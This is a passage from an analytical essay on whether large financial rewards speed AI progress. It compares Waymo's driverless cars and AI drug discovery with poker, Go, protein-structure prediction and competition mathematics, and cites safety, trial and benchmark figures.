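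Waymo's cars also seem to be much safer than human drivers. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that they had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, compared with 3.77 for people driving in the same areas. At those rates, Waymo's cars would have had about 180 such crashes over the full distance and human drivers more than 1,000, a difference far too large to be chance. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death.

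Waymo calculates these figures itself, and it decides where and when its cars drive. The figures come from five cities where snow is rare, so they don't show that the cars would be as safe in a Minnesota winter. The evidence on deaths is much weaker than the evidence on injuries. Waymo was adding about 50 million miles a quarter, so it probably passed 300 million miles during the summer of 2026, more than 17 years after the project began. But it meets Kalra and Paddock's test only if nobody died in a crash involving its cars. Even a death that another driver caused would count, because the human rate includes every death on the road.

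The cars still need some help from people. In the third quarter of 2026, remote staff assisted stopped cars 161,824 times in California, about once every 200 miles, according to Hubbard. These assists did not necessarily prevent crashes, but running a service with no remote staff would be a much harder technical problem.

Tesla relies on cameras, while Waymo's cars also use radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Tesla sells the public a driving system that owners have to supervise. In June 2025, Tesla began carrying paying passengers in Austin with an employee in each car, and in January 2026 it started some rides without one. Tesla's customers drive far more miles than Waymo's fleet, so a shortage of driving data can't explain why Tesla was later than Waymo. Its choice of sensors may have held it back. METR estimates that the time horizon of Tesla's system has grown by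 only about 0.6 doublings a year.

Tesla's crash counts are hard to compare with Waymo's. By early 2024, US regulators had linked Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver-assistance system, to at least 17 deaths and 736 crashes since 2019, according to The Week. But drivers were supposed to be watching the road in those cars, and the count isn't adjusted for miles driven.

### Technical delay and slow deployment

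Until about 2020, the delay was mostly technical. Arizona put few legal obstacles in the way of driverless cars, yet the first service open to everyone began there only in October 2020. Waymo didn't immediately launch similar services elsewhere. The service ran in Phoenix's suburbs, which have wide streets, few pedestrians and hardly any rain or snow, and Waymo treated it as a test case while building a new version of its system. According to Gulf News, the technology of the time could not merge into New York's Lincoln Tunnel as well as a human driver.

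Regulation has mattered more since the cars became good enough to expand. In August 2026, California approved a larger service area for Waymo that covers 18 counties, up from five in the company's previous filing. Waymo said it would expand gradually rather than start throughout the new area at once, which suggests that regulators were not the only obstacle. It had also stopped using freeways for more than two months that summer, and rides in California fell in July and August.

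A shortage of cars is harder to assess because Waymo doesn't publish the size of its fleet. It opened its new Ojai vans to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles only in August 2026 (Washenko, 2026, *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*). But in California, at least, cars don't seem to have been the main constraint that summer. Between the second and third quarters, Waymo's cars drove 18% more miles there while rides fell by 3%, and nearly half of the miles were without a passenger. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, Waymo may have been using cars to prepare for new areas, or the freeway pause may have left cars badly distributed.

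Cost may be the most lasting obstacle. Hong reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million. Some of that loss comes from the division's other businesses and from expansion, so it doesn't show that each ride loses money. Uber offers driverless rides through partners, and its head said they are less profitable for now than rides with human drivers, according to Asianet Newsable's *UBER CEO Targets 700 Fully Driverless Vehicles By Year-End*. Stephanie Brinley, an automotive analyst, said companies still have to prove that a robotaxi fleet costs less than paying drivers, according to Observer's *Uber CEO Dara Khosrowshahi Ramps Up Robotaxi Deals as Freight Revenue Jumps* (2026). A driverless car saves a driver's wage, but its owner has to pay for sensors, cleaning, remote staff and empty miles.

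Deployment is therefore still tiny compared with the market that attracted the investment. Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year, and Waymo's cars, at 50 million miles a quarter, drive about one in every 15,000 of those miles. Industry leaders have also kept moving their expected dates back. According to Movemnt, 91 decision-makers surveyed by McKinsey in January 2025 forecast slower adoption than before, even though Waymo's rides were multiplying.

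### Whether less money would have meant a longer delay

Waymo lasted partly because Alphabet kept funding it. The Conversation reports that Waymo lost $4.8 billion in 2020 and $5.2 billion in 2021, though these figures probably cover the whole division that includes Waymo. Outside investors helped later, with $5.6 billion in 2024 and $16 billion in February 2026, and Waymo borrowed another $5 billion in October. Uber and Lyft sold their self-driving units because they feared running out of cash. A company with less patient owners would probably have stopped before reaching the growth Waymo saw in 2024.

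Apple and General Motors ended their projects even though they could afford to continue. General Motors had already spent over $10 billion on Cruise. Budget size doesn't explain why Waymo succeeded and they didn't. Waymo had started earlier, and it didn't lose its permit over a crash.

Some of Waymo's progress came from research done for other purposes. From 2012, researchers working mostly on photographs greatly improved the neural networks that recognise objects, and every self-driving company benefited. To predict how other road users will move, Waymo also adopted the transformer, a type of network that Google researchers had designed in 2017 for translation. Nobody has measured how much of the improvement came from these methods and how much from Waymo's own engineering and data. Progress in chatbots can't account for the first driverless service, which opened two years before ChatGPT.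 It may matter more in future, since Waymo has experimented with a driving model built on Gemini, Google's general-purpose model.

The earlier model of effort and progress gives a rough estimate of the delay that less money would have caused. Google and Waymo took almost 12 years to open a driverless service to the public. If progress grows as effort raised to the power 0.1, a tenth of the money would have made this take about 15 years. With an exponent of 0.5, it would have taken 37 years. The low exponent looks more plausible for the industry's total spending, because much of the money after 2015 paid for acquisitions or for rival teams to solve the same problems. Cutting Waymo's own budget by nine-tenths would probably have slowed progress much more, especially after 2020, when it needed thousands of cars and staff in each new city.

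## Drug discovery: a large market with years between attempt and answer

Each attempt to develop a drug takes years and most attempts fail, but the reward for success is large. Takeda, a Japanese drug maker, expects peak sales of $3 billion to $6 billion from one psoriasis pill, zasocitinib, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda's zasocitinib proves 'top-notch' for difficult-to-treat psoriasis in phase 3 update*. Venture capitalists have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade, according to Primack and Rychlewski's *AI is not yet driving drug development* (2026). AI has become much better at designing molecules, but there is still little evidence that it makes drugs more likely to help patients.

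### From target to approval

A drug project starts with a target, usually a protein that researchers think drives a disease. They look for a molecule that changes what the protein does, adjust it until it could work as a medicine, and test it in cells and animals. Then they test it on people in three phases. The table takes its trial figures from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as given in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026), and the length of the early work from Santoro (2026), who writes about business and the drug industry.

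| Stage | Question | Typical length | Share that moves on | Main uses of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target to drug candidate | Which protein, and which molecule? | 4 to 6 years | | designing molecules, sometimes choosing targets |
| Phase I, 20 to 100 people | Is it safe, and at what dose? | several months | about 70% | matching patients to trials, monitoring data |
| Phase II, up to several hundred patients | Does it seem to work? | several months to 2 years | about 33% | same |
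| Phase III, 300 to 3,000 patients | Does it work better than the alternative? | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% | same |
| Review | Should the regulator approve it? | about a year | | drafting documents |

Multiplying the three pass rates gives a 6% to 7% chance of getting through all the trials. *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* gives a similar figure, with 7.9% of drugs that enter Phase I winning approval. It puts the whole process at 10 to 15 years, with a median of 8.3 years for the clinical part. The 8.3 years is longer than the trials themselves usually take, partly because companies have to recruit patients and prepare for the next phase.

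Failures make successful drugs expensive. Santoro gives an average cost of about $4 million for a Phase I study, $13 million for Phase II and $20 million or far more for Phase III. Yet a common estimate of the cost per approved drug, including failures, is $2.6 billion. A more recent estimate is $879 million.

Phase I mostly tests the molecule, while Phase II tests whether acting on the target helps patients. AI has helped more with the molecule than with the target. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, found that most AI projects from smaller drug companies used AI to design a molecule for a known target, while fewer used it to find the target.

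### Sixty years of falling productivity

Drug research had become less productive long before AI companies arrived. In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), Jack Scannell and co-authors found that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950, a fall of about 80-fold after inflation. They called this Eroom's Law, spelling "Moore" backwards, after Moore's Law (the steady doubling of transistors on a chip). In a later essay for the OECD, Scannell points out that some of the industry's tools improved as fast as computer chips over the same period, and DNA sequencing improved faster.

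Scannell and his co-authors blamed four things. A new drug has to improve on older ones, which stay on the market and become cheap. Regulators have become more cautious. Companies tended to respond to problems by adding people and money. They also put too much faith in laboratory tests of huge numbers of molecules, although a molecule that does well in those tests may not help patients.

The decline seems to have stopped around 2010. *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020) reported that productivity had risen somewhat since then, partly because companies had better evidence about the causes of disease and worked more on rare conditions. AI is unlikely to explain a change that began so early. There is no sign of a further jump in 2025. Roland reports that 79 new drugs reached patients worldwide that year and success rates held steady, but development times matched the longest of the past decade.

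Eroom's Law is consistent with the studies that found more new drugs in larger markets. Those studies mostly compared categories of drug, and a larger market can attract more drugs than a smaller one even while drugs in both become more expensive to find. For AI, the long decline in new drugs per research dollar is a reason not to assume that a much better laboratory tool will produce many more medicines.

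### What investors have paid for

The largest investment figures overstate the effort going into AI drug discovery. Investment and licensing deals in the field came to $43 billion in 2025 and $46 billion in the first half of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion*. But most of the money in a licensing deal depends on later success. Singh's *AI in drug discovery* (2026) found that several partnerships announced at more than $5 billion in 2025 paid only 2% upfront, or $100 million on a $5 billion deal.

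Investors have also paid large sums well before any trial. Isomorphic Labs, an Alphabet company that grew out of DeepMind's work on protein structures, raised $2.1 billion in May 2026 without having disclosed a drug candidate, according to BioSpace's *5 largest VC rounds of H1 2026* (2026). IntuitionLabs reports that its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had expected trials by the end of 2025 and later moved the date to the end of 2026.

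Santoro argues that money has crowded into designing molecules, where so many firms can now do the work that competition holds down returns. Daphne Koller, who runs the AI drug company insitro, found similar crowding in the choice of targets. *AI in Drug R&D* (Shaywitz, 2026) reports that in 2024, about a quarter of the industry's drug-target pairings involved 37 targets, each with more than 50 drugs aimed at it. The number of drugs in development had nearly doubled in ten years, but far fewer new targets were entering development each year. Larger rewards seem to have led companies to make more attempts at the same ideas.

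### How AI-discovered drugs have done in trials

Jayatunga and colleagues published the first careful count in 2024. According to *The Omics-Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost-Effective Precision Medicine*, they searched the projects of more than 100 companies built around AI and found 75 drugs that had entered trials since 2015. Most were still in trials. Of the 24 that had finished Phase I, 21 succeeded, and of the 10 that had finished Phase II, four did.

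Luck alone probably doesn't explain the Phase I result. If the true success rate were 70%, as the FDA's figures suggest, 24 drugs would produce 21 or more successes only about 4% of the time. But the choice of projects may explain part of the result. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports an objection from Andreas Bender and colleagues that most AI projects deal with well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway.

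The Phase II result is much weaker evidence, because four successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%. AI could have doubled or halved the usual rate, and this sample might not have shown it.

Later counts agree about Phase I but not about Phase II. Roland found that AI projects at small companies had a 75% success rate in Phase I over the latest three years, well above the rate at similar companies that didn't use AI, but found no difference in Phase II. PYMNTS reported in November 2026 that 45% of drugs from AI companies advanced from Phase II, compared with 29% across the industry.

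Much of this disagreement comes from using different baselines. Jayatunga's 40% matches the figure many people take as the historical average for Phase II, but the same four successes would look like an improvement against the 29% that PYMNTS uses. Roland's comparison is the fairest of the three because it matches companies by type and size, though he warns that his sample is also small.

### Rentosertib: an AI-chosen target and an AI-designed molecule

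Rentosertib is the best test so far of AI at both early steps. Insilico Medicine, a Hong Kong-listed company, used AI to pick a protein called TNIK as a target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and then to design rentosertib, a molecule that blocks it. This took about 18 months, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. Santoro puts the cost at about $2.6 million.

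In 2025 Insilico published a trial of 71 patients in China, who took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks, in groups of about 18. The trial mainly tested safety, but it also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a patient can breathe out after a full breath. According to *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*, patients on the highest single dose, 60 mg once a day, gained an average of 98.4 mL, while those on the placebo lost 20.3 mL. A few unusual patients can shift the average in groups this small, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that worsens over years.

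Insilico gave the drug to its first Phase III patient in September 2026. The trial will treat 320 patients for 52 weeks each at 47 sites in China and should run until the end of 2029, according to City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026). It will take about twice as long as all the AI discovery work.

Other AI companies have had worse results. Recursion tested a drug for a condition of the brain's blood vessels and found that it was safe but showed little sign of working (Fortune, *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive*, 2025). The company has since dropped it. Verge Genomics used AI to find a drug candidate for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, but the drug did not get past an early trial (Bilodeau, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, 2026).

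### Zasocitinib and the question of credit

Zasocitinib, Takeda's psoriasis pill, has much stronger evidence behind it. Takeda reports that in two Phase III trials of 1,801 patients in total, about 70% of those taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks. In the two trials, the rates were 11% and 13% on a placebo, and 32% and 30% on apremilast, an existing pill. In another trial, zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of more than 35% of patients, over 2.5 times the rate for Sotyktu, a competing drug from Bristol Myers Squibb. The FDA expects to decide whether to approve it in the first quarter of 2027.

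Nimbus Therapeutics discovered zasocitinib and sold it to Takeda for $4 billion upfront. News reports often call the drug AI-designed, which is only partly right, because Nimbus combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Such simulations use the forces between atoms to calculate how strongly a molecule will bind to a protein, and chemists used them long before the present AI boom. Nobody has published an estimate of how much the machine learning added.

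AI also didn't have to find the target, which is the hardest part. Sotyktu blocks the same protein, TYK2, so there was already good evidence that blocking it would help people with psoriasis. Zasocitinib's success suggests that computation can produce a better molecule for a known target, but we learn little from it about whether AI can find new targets.

### Whether any AI-discovered drug has been approved

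As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI, according to IntuitionLabs (2026). AIAIAI.FYI still listed none as of its last check on 18 November.

In September 2026, China's regulator gave conditional approval to Mprosevir, a treatment for mild to moderate COVID-19 that its developers call AI-assisted, according to Global Times' *China's first AI-assisted innovative drug approved for marketing*. A laboratory method picked more than 100 promising molecules from a library of 49 billion, and an AI model cut these to nine within days. Six of the nine worked well in tests. The researchers say AI also helped them improve the chosen molecule. But the laboratory method did most of the initial narrowing, so whether Mprosevir counts as an AI drug depends on the definition. This account comes from the developers through state media.

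Mprosevir took only three and a half years from the discovery of the candidate to the end of its trials. AI saved some time, but the shortness of the illness probably saved more. A mild COVID-19 infection is over within weeks, so researchers can soon see whether a drug helped. Waiting times also differed in the study of cancer trials, where companies did less research on patients who survive longer.

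### Why success in trials matters more than speed

Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and another eight to get through trials and review. If AI makes discovery four times as fast and the rest stays the same, the total falls from twelve years to nine, a cut of only 25%. Even if discovery took no time, the drug would still take eight years.

Companies could shorten those eight years somewhat. Roland blames recent delays partly on slow patient recruitment and longer gaps between trials, and a company with more money can recruit at more hospitals or prepare the next trial early. But a trial that treats each patient for 52 weeks takes at least that long, no matter how much computing power the company has.

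Raising the chance of success has a larger effect. Suppose an industry starts from nothing and, once its discovery work is done, puts 100 drugs into trials each year. With successive pass rates of 70%, 33% and 30%, about seven of each year's drugs win approval. The table compares three improvements, using Santoro's average trial costs.

| Change | First approvals | Approved within 20 years | Approved within 30 years | Trial cost per approved drug |
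|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | year 12 | 56 | 126 | $256 million |
| Discovery takes 1 year, not 4 | year 9 | 77 | 147 | $256 million |
| Phase I success rises from 70% to 90% | year 12 | 72 | 162 | $243 million |
| Phase II success doubles to 66% | year 12 | 112 | 252 | $161 million |

Faster discovery produces more drugs at first, but after year 15, doubling the Phase II success rate produces more in total. The gap then keeps growing, because faster discovery brings the same drugs forward by three years, while the higher success rate doubles the number approved every year.

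AI companies seem to have achieved something like the Phase I improvement, which barely reduces the cost per drug. More drugs pass Phase I, but two-thirds of them fail in Phase II, which costs over three times as much. The example leaves out discovery costs and uses a low figure for Phase III. At $100 million per Phase III trial, doubling Phase II success would save 18% instead of 37%, but the Phase I improvement would save only about 2%. Bender and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with their own model in *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*. Shaywitz, a co-author, writes that success in trials, especially around Phase II, had more effect than equal improvements in speed or cost.

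### Too early to judge, or looking in the wrong place

Ren Feng, Insilico's co-chief executive, told City News Service that AI drugs have not yet shown a higher success rate in trials than other drugs, mainly because too few have finished the late stages. He has an interest in urging patience, but a sample-size calculation supports his explanation. Even if AI raised Phase II success from 40% to 60%, a study would need about 47 completed projects to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, and Jayatunga and colleagues had ten.

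Critics base their case more on the reasons for failure than on the record. Koller expects AI to transform medicine eventually, but she says researchers don't yet understand human biology well enough for AI to find cures in existing knowledge. She compares current drug design to making keys for the wrong locks. Derek Lowe, a chemist and writer quoted by Primack and Rychlewski, doubts that anyone knows how to clean up the available cell data for machine learning, or whether it can be done. More data of the same kind may not help, because a result in one type of cell often doesn't predict what will happen in a patient.

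This side better explains why progress has been uneven. A laboratory can quickly test whether a newly designed molecule binds to a protein. Finding out whether a drug slows a brain disease takes years, so a model gets very few results to learn from. Bender and colleagues note that databases list more than a million molecules known to act on some biological target, but only thousands of drugs have ever reached the market. AI could find many more such molecules without bringing many more drugs to market.

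Trials could give an answer sooner if researchers found early signs, such as a change in the blood, that reliably predict whether a patient will benefit. But researchers have to follow many patients to the end before they can trust such a sign, and regulators demand strong proof before accepting it. Scannell also points out that a company can patent a molecule and keep much of the profit, whereas a better test for a disease may help its competitors just as much. If so, companies have the least to gain financially from the work that would speed up drug development most, even though the market for drugs is huge. Santoro disagrees, and thinks a company that reduced the failure rate even slightly would earn far more than yet another company that designs molecules. That seems plausible if the company can keep its method secret and use it to choose its own drugs, but not if regulators and other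 companies have to see the evidence before anyone can use it.

Michael Levitt, who won the 2013 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, agrees with the critics' diagnosis but is more hopeful. He told an audience in Shanghai that there are good computer models of atoms and proteins but not of patients. He would not be surprised if Phase III results became predictable within five years. Researchers could test this without waiting for new AI drugs if they published AI predictions for trials already under way, including those of ordinary drugs, and scored them as the results arrived.

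## Games, proteins and mathematics: fast progress with little money at stake

AI has also caught up with the best humans in domains where success paid little or nothing, mainly poker, Go, predicting the shapes of proteins, and competition mathematics. Poker differs from the others because a good program could win money from strangers, so it shows what sort of effort a cash reward attracts and whether that effort produced the best programs.

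### The money in online poker

Online poker sites earned about $1.4 billion in 2004 and had about 1.8 million players a month, according to *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You’re a Bot* (Kushner, 2005). More recently, their revenue was about $3 billion a year, and players may have bet $100 billion or more, according to Bloomberg's *The Geniuses Who Invented the World’s Best Poker Bots* (2024). The owner of a bot (a program that plays in place of a person) could keep only what it won from weaker players, but didn't have to find customers.

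Many people tried to make money from poker bots. A group of Russian students built one called "the brain", ran it day and night, and then let partners use it for a share of their winnings. Others sold bots for around $80 each. In *Poker bots invade the virtual casino* (Henn, 2011), one seller said that his bot could beat the cheaper tables but not the expensive ones, and that he made far more from selling bots than from playing.

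To make money, a poker bot only has to beat the people at its table and avoid being caught. Poker sites hired computer scientists to find bots, and Full Tilt Poker confiscated the accounts of hundreds of players. The Russian group kept finding ways around such defences, and later sold bots to poker sites that wanted their tables to look busy. Some of the effort attracted by the money therefore went into evading detection and finding buyers, which didn't make the bots better at poker.

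It is hard to tell how good the commercial bots were. Bloomberg reports that the Russian bot beat programs from Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Alberta in the world computer poker contest in 2012 and 2013. But *Champions Declared in AI Poker Tournament*, an IEEE Spectrum article by a member of the Alberta team, reports that the bot won none of the six titles in 2012. Alberta won three, a hobbyist named Eric Jackson won two, and an Australian program won one. The Russian bot may have finished ahead of some university programs without winning an event.

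Jackson built his program on low-end machines, while Alberta had supercomputers. Alberta's Computer Poker Research Group (2010) reports that two years earlier, entrants listed without a university had won both events in two-player limit poker, a simpler game with fixed bet sizes. So in the early 2010s universities were not far ahead of people working alone. The best private bots may also never have entered a public contest.

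### Libratus and Pluribus

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, researchers at Carnegie Mellon, built the first programs to beat top professionals at no-limit poker, where players choose how much to bet. Libratus played the two-player game and Pluribus the six-player game. The table's figures come from Brown and Sandholm's papers, *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* for Libratus and *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* for Pluribus, except the computing figure for Libratus, which comes from Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's *Life Isn’t Chess—Times Six*.

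| | Libratus, January 2017 | Pluribus, June 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents | 4 specialists, one at a time | 13 professionals, five at a time |
| Hands played | 120,000 | 10,000 |
| Win rate, in thousandths of a big blind per hand | 147 | 48 |
| Computing used to prepare | about 15 million core hours | 12,400 core hours |
| Money set aside for the human players | $200,000 | $50,000 |

The big blind is a bet that one player must make before seeing any cards. It was 100 chips in the Libratus match, so the program won an average of 14.7 chips a hand. Libratus finished 1,766,250 chips ahead, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*.

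In May 2015, Claudico, an earlier Carnegie Mellon program, finished 80,000 hands against four professionals 732,713 chips behind (Spice and Watts, 2015, *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest*). With the same big blind, Claudico lost about 92 thousandths of a big blind per hand, and its successor, Libratus, won 147 thousandths per hand twenty months later. But these programs drew on two decades of research in Sandholm's laboratory, according to IJCAI's *Libratus live demonstration*. Poker AI progressed quickly at the end and cost little throughout, but the whole project took longer than Waymo's.

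The evidence for Pluribus is weaker than for Libratus. Its win rate had a standard error of 25, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to almost 100. In a second test, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus and lost by 32 on average, with a standard error of 15. Brown later added Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the best player of this form of poker. He lost by only 5, with a standard error of 10, which is indistinguishable from a draw. A commenter on gwern's *Pluribus*, which collects these results, had spoken to one of the professionals and said the player thought the program had weaknesses, though if it did, nobody exploited them during the test.

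Both programs learned by counterfactual regret minimisation, a method published in 2007. A program starts by playing at random against copies of itself. After each hand, it calculates how much better or worse it would have done with every other choice, and adds the difference to a running total for that choice. If it folded and lost 100 chips where calling would have won 300, the total for calling rises by 400, and the program will call more often in that situation. It can repeat this billions of times without an outside opponent, a customer or any real money.

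In a two-player game, the program's average strategy approaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy. An opponent can't beat such a strategy in the long run, even after studying it. A trading strategy has no such protection from rivals who adapt. The two-player guarantee doesn't extend to six players, but the method still worked well with six.

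Brown said poker took longer than chess or Go because most researchers had neglected games with hidden information and needed time to find the right algorithms. A better algorithm also explains why Pluribus cost so little. Libratus worked out its play to the end of the hand, while Pluribus looked only a few moves ahead and estimated the rest. This helped cut the computing needed for preparation about 1,200-fold, even though Pluribus played a harder game.

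Brown and Sandholm put the cost of preparing Pluribus at about $144. At the same price per core hour, Libratus would have cost about $174,000. Other estimates of the computing Libratus needed are higher, including 19 million core hours in Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's *PSC System Powers Libratus, and More* and 25 million in Communications of the ACM, which also includes computing during the match. Even the highest estimate would cost only about $290,000 at that price.

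### What the researchers did with a winning program

If each chip had been worth a dollar, Pluribus would have won about $1,000 an hour, according to a press report that gwern quotes. At that rate, it would have earned back the $144 in nine minutes. At a more ordinary table with a big blind of $1, it would have needed about 14 hours. These figures exclude the site's fees and assume that good players would have stayed at the table.

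Brown and Sandholm did not use it that way. They withheld the code of both programs because people play poker for money, and they judged that the risks of releasing it outweighed the benefits. "This is about advancing A.I., not about making a poker bot," Brown told Fortune (2019). He worked for Facebook, which paid the human players and had no specific plans for the program, according to Quartz.

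They did have a financial interest in the technology, because they part-owned a company, Strategic Machine, which had an exclusive licence to it. A second company, Strategy Robot, was also selling the laboratory's methods. But these companies hoped to sell to businesses and the military. The US National Science Foundation and the US Army Research Office helped fund the work, and Libratus ran on a public supercomputer for which the foundation had provided $17.2 million, according to TribLive.

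Online poker offered profits for well over a decade and attracted capable people, but the decisive advances came from a small group with other motives. Secret bots could have been better than is publicly known, but they would not have needed to beat the world's best players, because weaker opponents were much more profitable.

### Go and the shapes of proteins

There was less money in Go than in poker. A few companies sold Go programs to hobbyists, and there was one large prize. The Taiwanese businessman Ing Chang-ki offered more than $1 million for a program that could beat a junior champion, but the offer expired in 2000, long before AlphaGo, and no program had come close. The prize was large for such a small field, but the methods that later worked, and the computers to run them, did not yet exist.

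AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015 (Silver et al., 2016, *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*). It beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016 and Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, 3–0 in May 2017. Google put up the $1 million prize for the match against Lee, and its subsidiary DeepMind gave the winnings to charity. After the match against Ke, DeepMind retired AlphaGo from competition, whereas a company that wanted to earn money from Go would have kept playing or sold the program.

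Predicting protein structure is closer to a real market. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which drug designers often need to know. Finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Every two years since 1994, teams in a contest called CASP, which has no cash prize, have predicted shapes that laboratories have found but not yet published. The main score, from 0 to 100, is the average of the percentages of the protein placed within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the true position (an ångström is about the width of an atom). DeepMind treated a score of about 90 as comparable to a laboratory result.

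For a decade before DeepMind entered, the best teams scored around 40 or less on the hardest proteins. Its program AlphaFold came first in 2018 with nearly 60. A redesigned version scored 87 on the hardest proteins in 2020 and 92.4 across all the proteins. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper and colleagues, 2021) put the program's typical error in placing a protein's backbone at 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method.

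Drug companies were already paying for software that models molecules, but they spent little on it by the industry's standards. Schrödinger, one of the leading suppliers, earned about $67 million from software in 2019. DeepMind gave up much of what it could have charged for AlphaFold by publishing the code in 2021 and giving away the predictions. Alphabet founded its drug company, Isomorphic Labs, only after the 2020 contest, but it may have had such a business in mind earlier. AlphaFold is therefore weaker evidence than AlphaGo against the claim that large financial rewards speed up AI progress.

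### Mathematics

Few people pay for proofs, although mathematics has some prizes. In 2023 the trading firm XTX Markets created a $10 million fund, including $5 million for an AI that could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The developer had to share the model publicly, so the closed models that first reached gold-medal standard did not qualify.

The Olympiad sets six problems, each worth seven points. Contestants write proofs and markers can give partial credit, so claims about AI's results depend on who marks the answers.

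| Year | System | Score out of 42 | Medal standard | Who marked the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 | silver | two mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers |
| 2025 | Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think | 35 | gold | the Olympiad's own coordinators |
| 2025 | an unreleased OpenAI model | 35 | gold | three former medallists recruited by OpenAI |

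The seven-point gain doesn't measure the whole improvement. In 2024 people had to translate the problems into a formal language that a computer can check, and the systems took up to three days on some of them. In 2025 both models read the problems in English and finished each of the two sessions within the contest's limit of four and a half hours. Of the two 2025 scores, only Google's was official, and the coordinators checked the proofs but not how the model had produced them.

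Christiano and Yudkowsky had bet on this contest. Christiano had put the chance that an AI would win gold by 2025 at about 8%, and Yudkowsky had put it at 16% or more. The result favours Yudkowsky, though one event can't show that his general view is right.

FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, covers harder mathematics, using problems whose answers a program can check. The hardest group, Tier 4, originally had 50 research-level problems, and the best model solved about 5% of them in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved 42 out of 43, or 97.6%. It then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

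The two scores are for different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected set with 43 Tier 4 problems, after an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The errors can't explain much of the increase, because even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a model that scored 5% would have solved only about 9% of the rest. A more serious doubt is that OpenAI paid for much of FrontierMath and had access to many of its problems and solutions. It had agreed not to train on them, and Epoch withheld some, but outsiders can't check what effect this access had.

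### Who paid for the work

Money may still have mattered, since profitable companies paid for most of this work. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, the year before AlphaFold's best result at CASP, and Alphabet waived £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. Research that seems to have no commercial aim can still be an investment. In SuperDataScience's *A.I. For Crushing Humans at Poker and Board Games*, Brown explained such spending by saying that his employer was "thinking long term" and wanted to use breakthroughs quickly.

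Prestige is part of that investment. A famous victory helps a laboratory recruit researchers who could earn as much elsewhere, and it persuades customers and investors that its other products are good. The pursuit of prestige would also explain why DeepMind stopped playing Go once it had beaten the top-ranked player, since there was little more prestige to win. But scientific curiosity would explain that too, because researchers who have solved one problem usually want another. Brown, for example, moved on to the board game Diplomacy. Nobody has measured how much either motive contributed.

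For mathematics, the commercial motive is easier to see. The first training tasks developers bought were in mathematics and coding, and they sell the models they train on them. OpenAI described its Olympiad model as a general-purpose reasoning model, not one built for the contest. Brown, who had joined OpenAI by then, was on the team. In talks about reasoning models, he has cited his poker programs, which played far better when they had time to compute before acting. So even research on a game can contribute to a product, although nobody could have estimated the commercial value of that research when Libratus was playing in a Pittsburgh casino.

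These replies explain why companies paid for the research, but they don't support the claim that the money in a domain predicts its progress. If the stake in Go includes reputation, recruitment and any later product, as well as what a Go program can earn, then every company-funded project has a large stake, and forecasters can no longer use the claim to predict which domain will progress first.

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 26 months after Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. Waymo also had access to Alphabet's wealth and had a much larger potential market, but it took almost 12 years to open its driverless service to the public. The two problems are very different, but the parent company's money can't explain the difference in speed, because both projects had access to it.

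These four domains show that AI can progress quickly without a large financial stake in the domain itself. They were chosen because progress was fast, so they don't show how often this happens. They also don't rule out that a larger stake would have sped up progress. If a Go program had been worth $10 billion a year, somebody might have built AlphaGo a few years earlier.

Whether large general funding is necessary depends on the domain. Poker needed little, at least by 2019. AlphaFold's final training took less than two weeks on 128 of Google's specialised processors, but it relied on about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had put in a public archive over half a century. The archive's managers estimate that replacing each structure would cost roughly $100,000, or about $17 billion for all of them. Public and charitable funders had paid for most of this work as part of their support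 for science in general. The mathematics results of 2025 and 2026 came from general-purpose models that only a few very well-funded companies could build, so they probably required a great deal of money, though hardly any of it came from people who wanted advances in mathematics.

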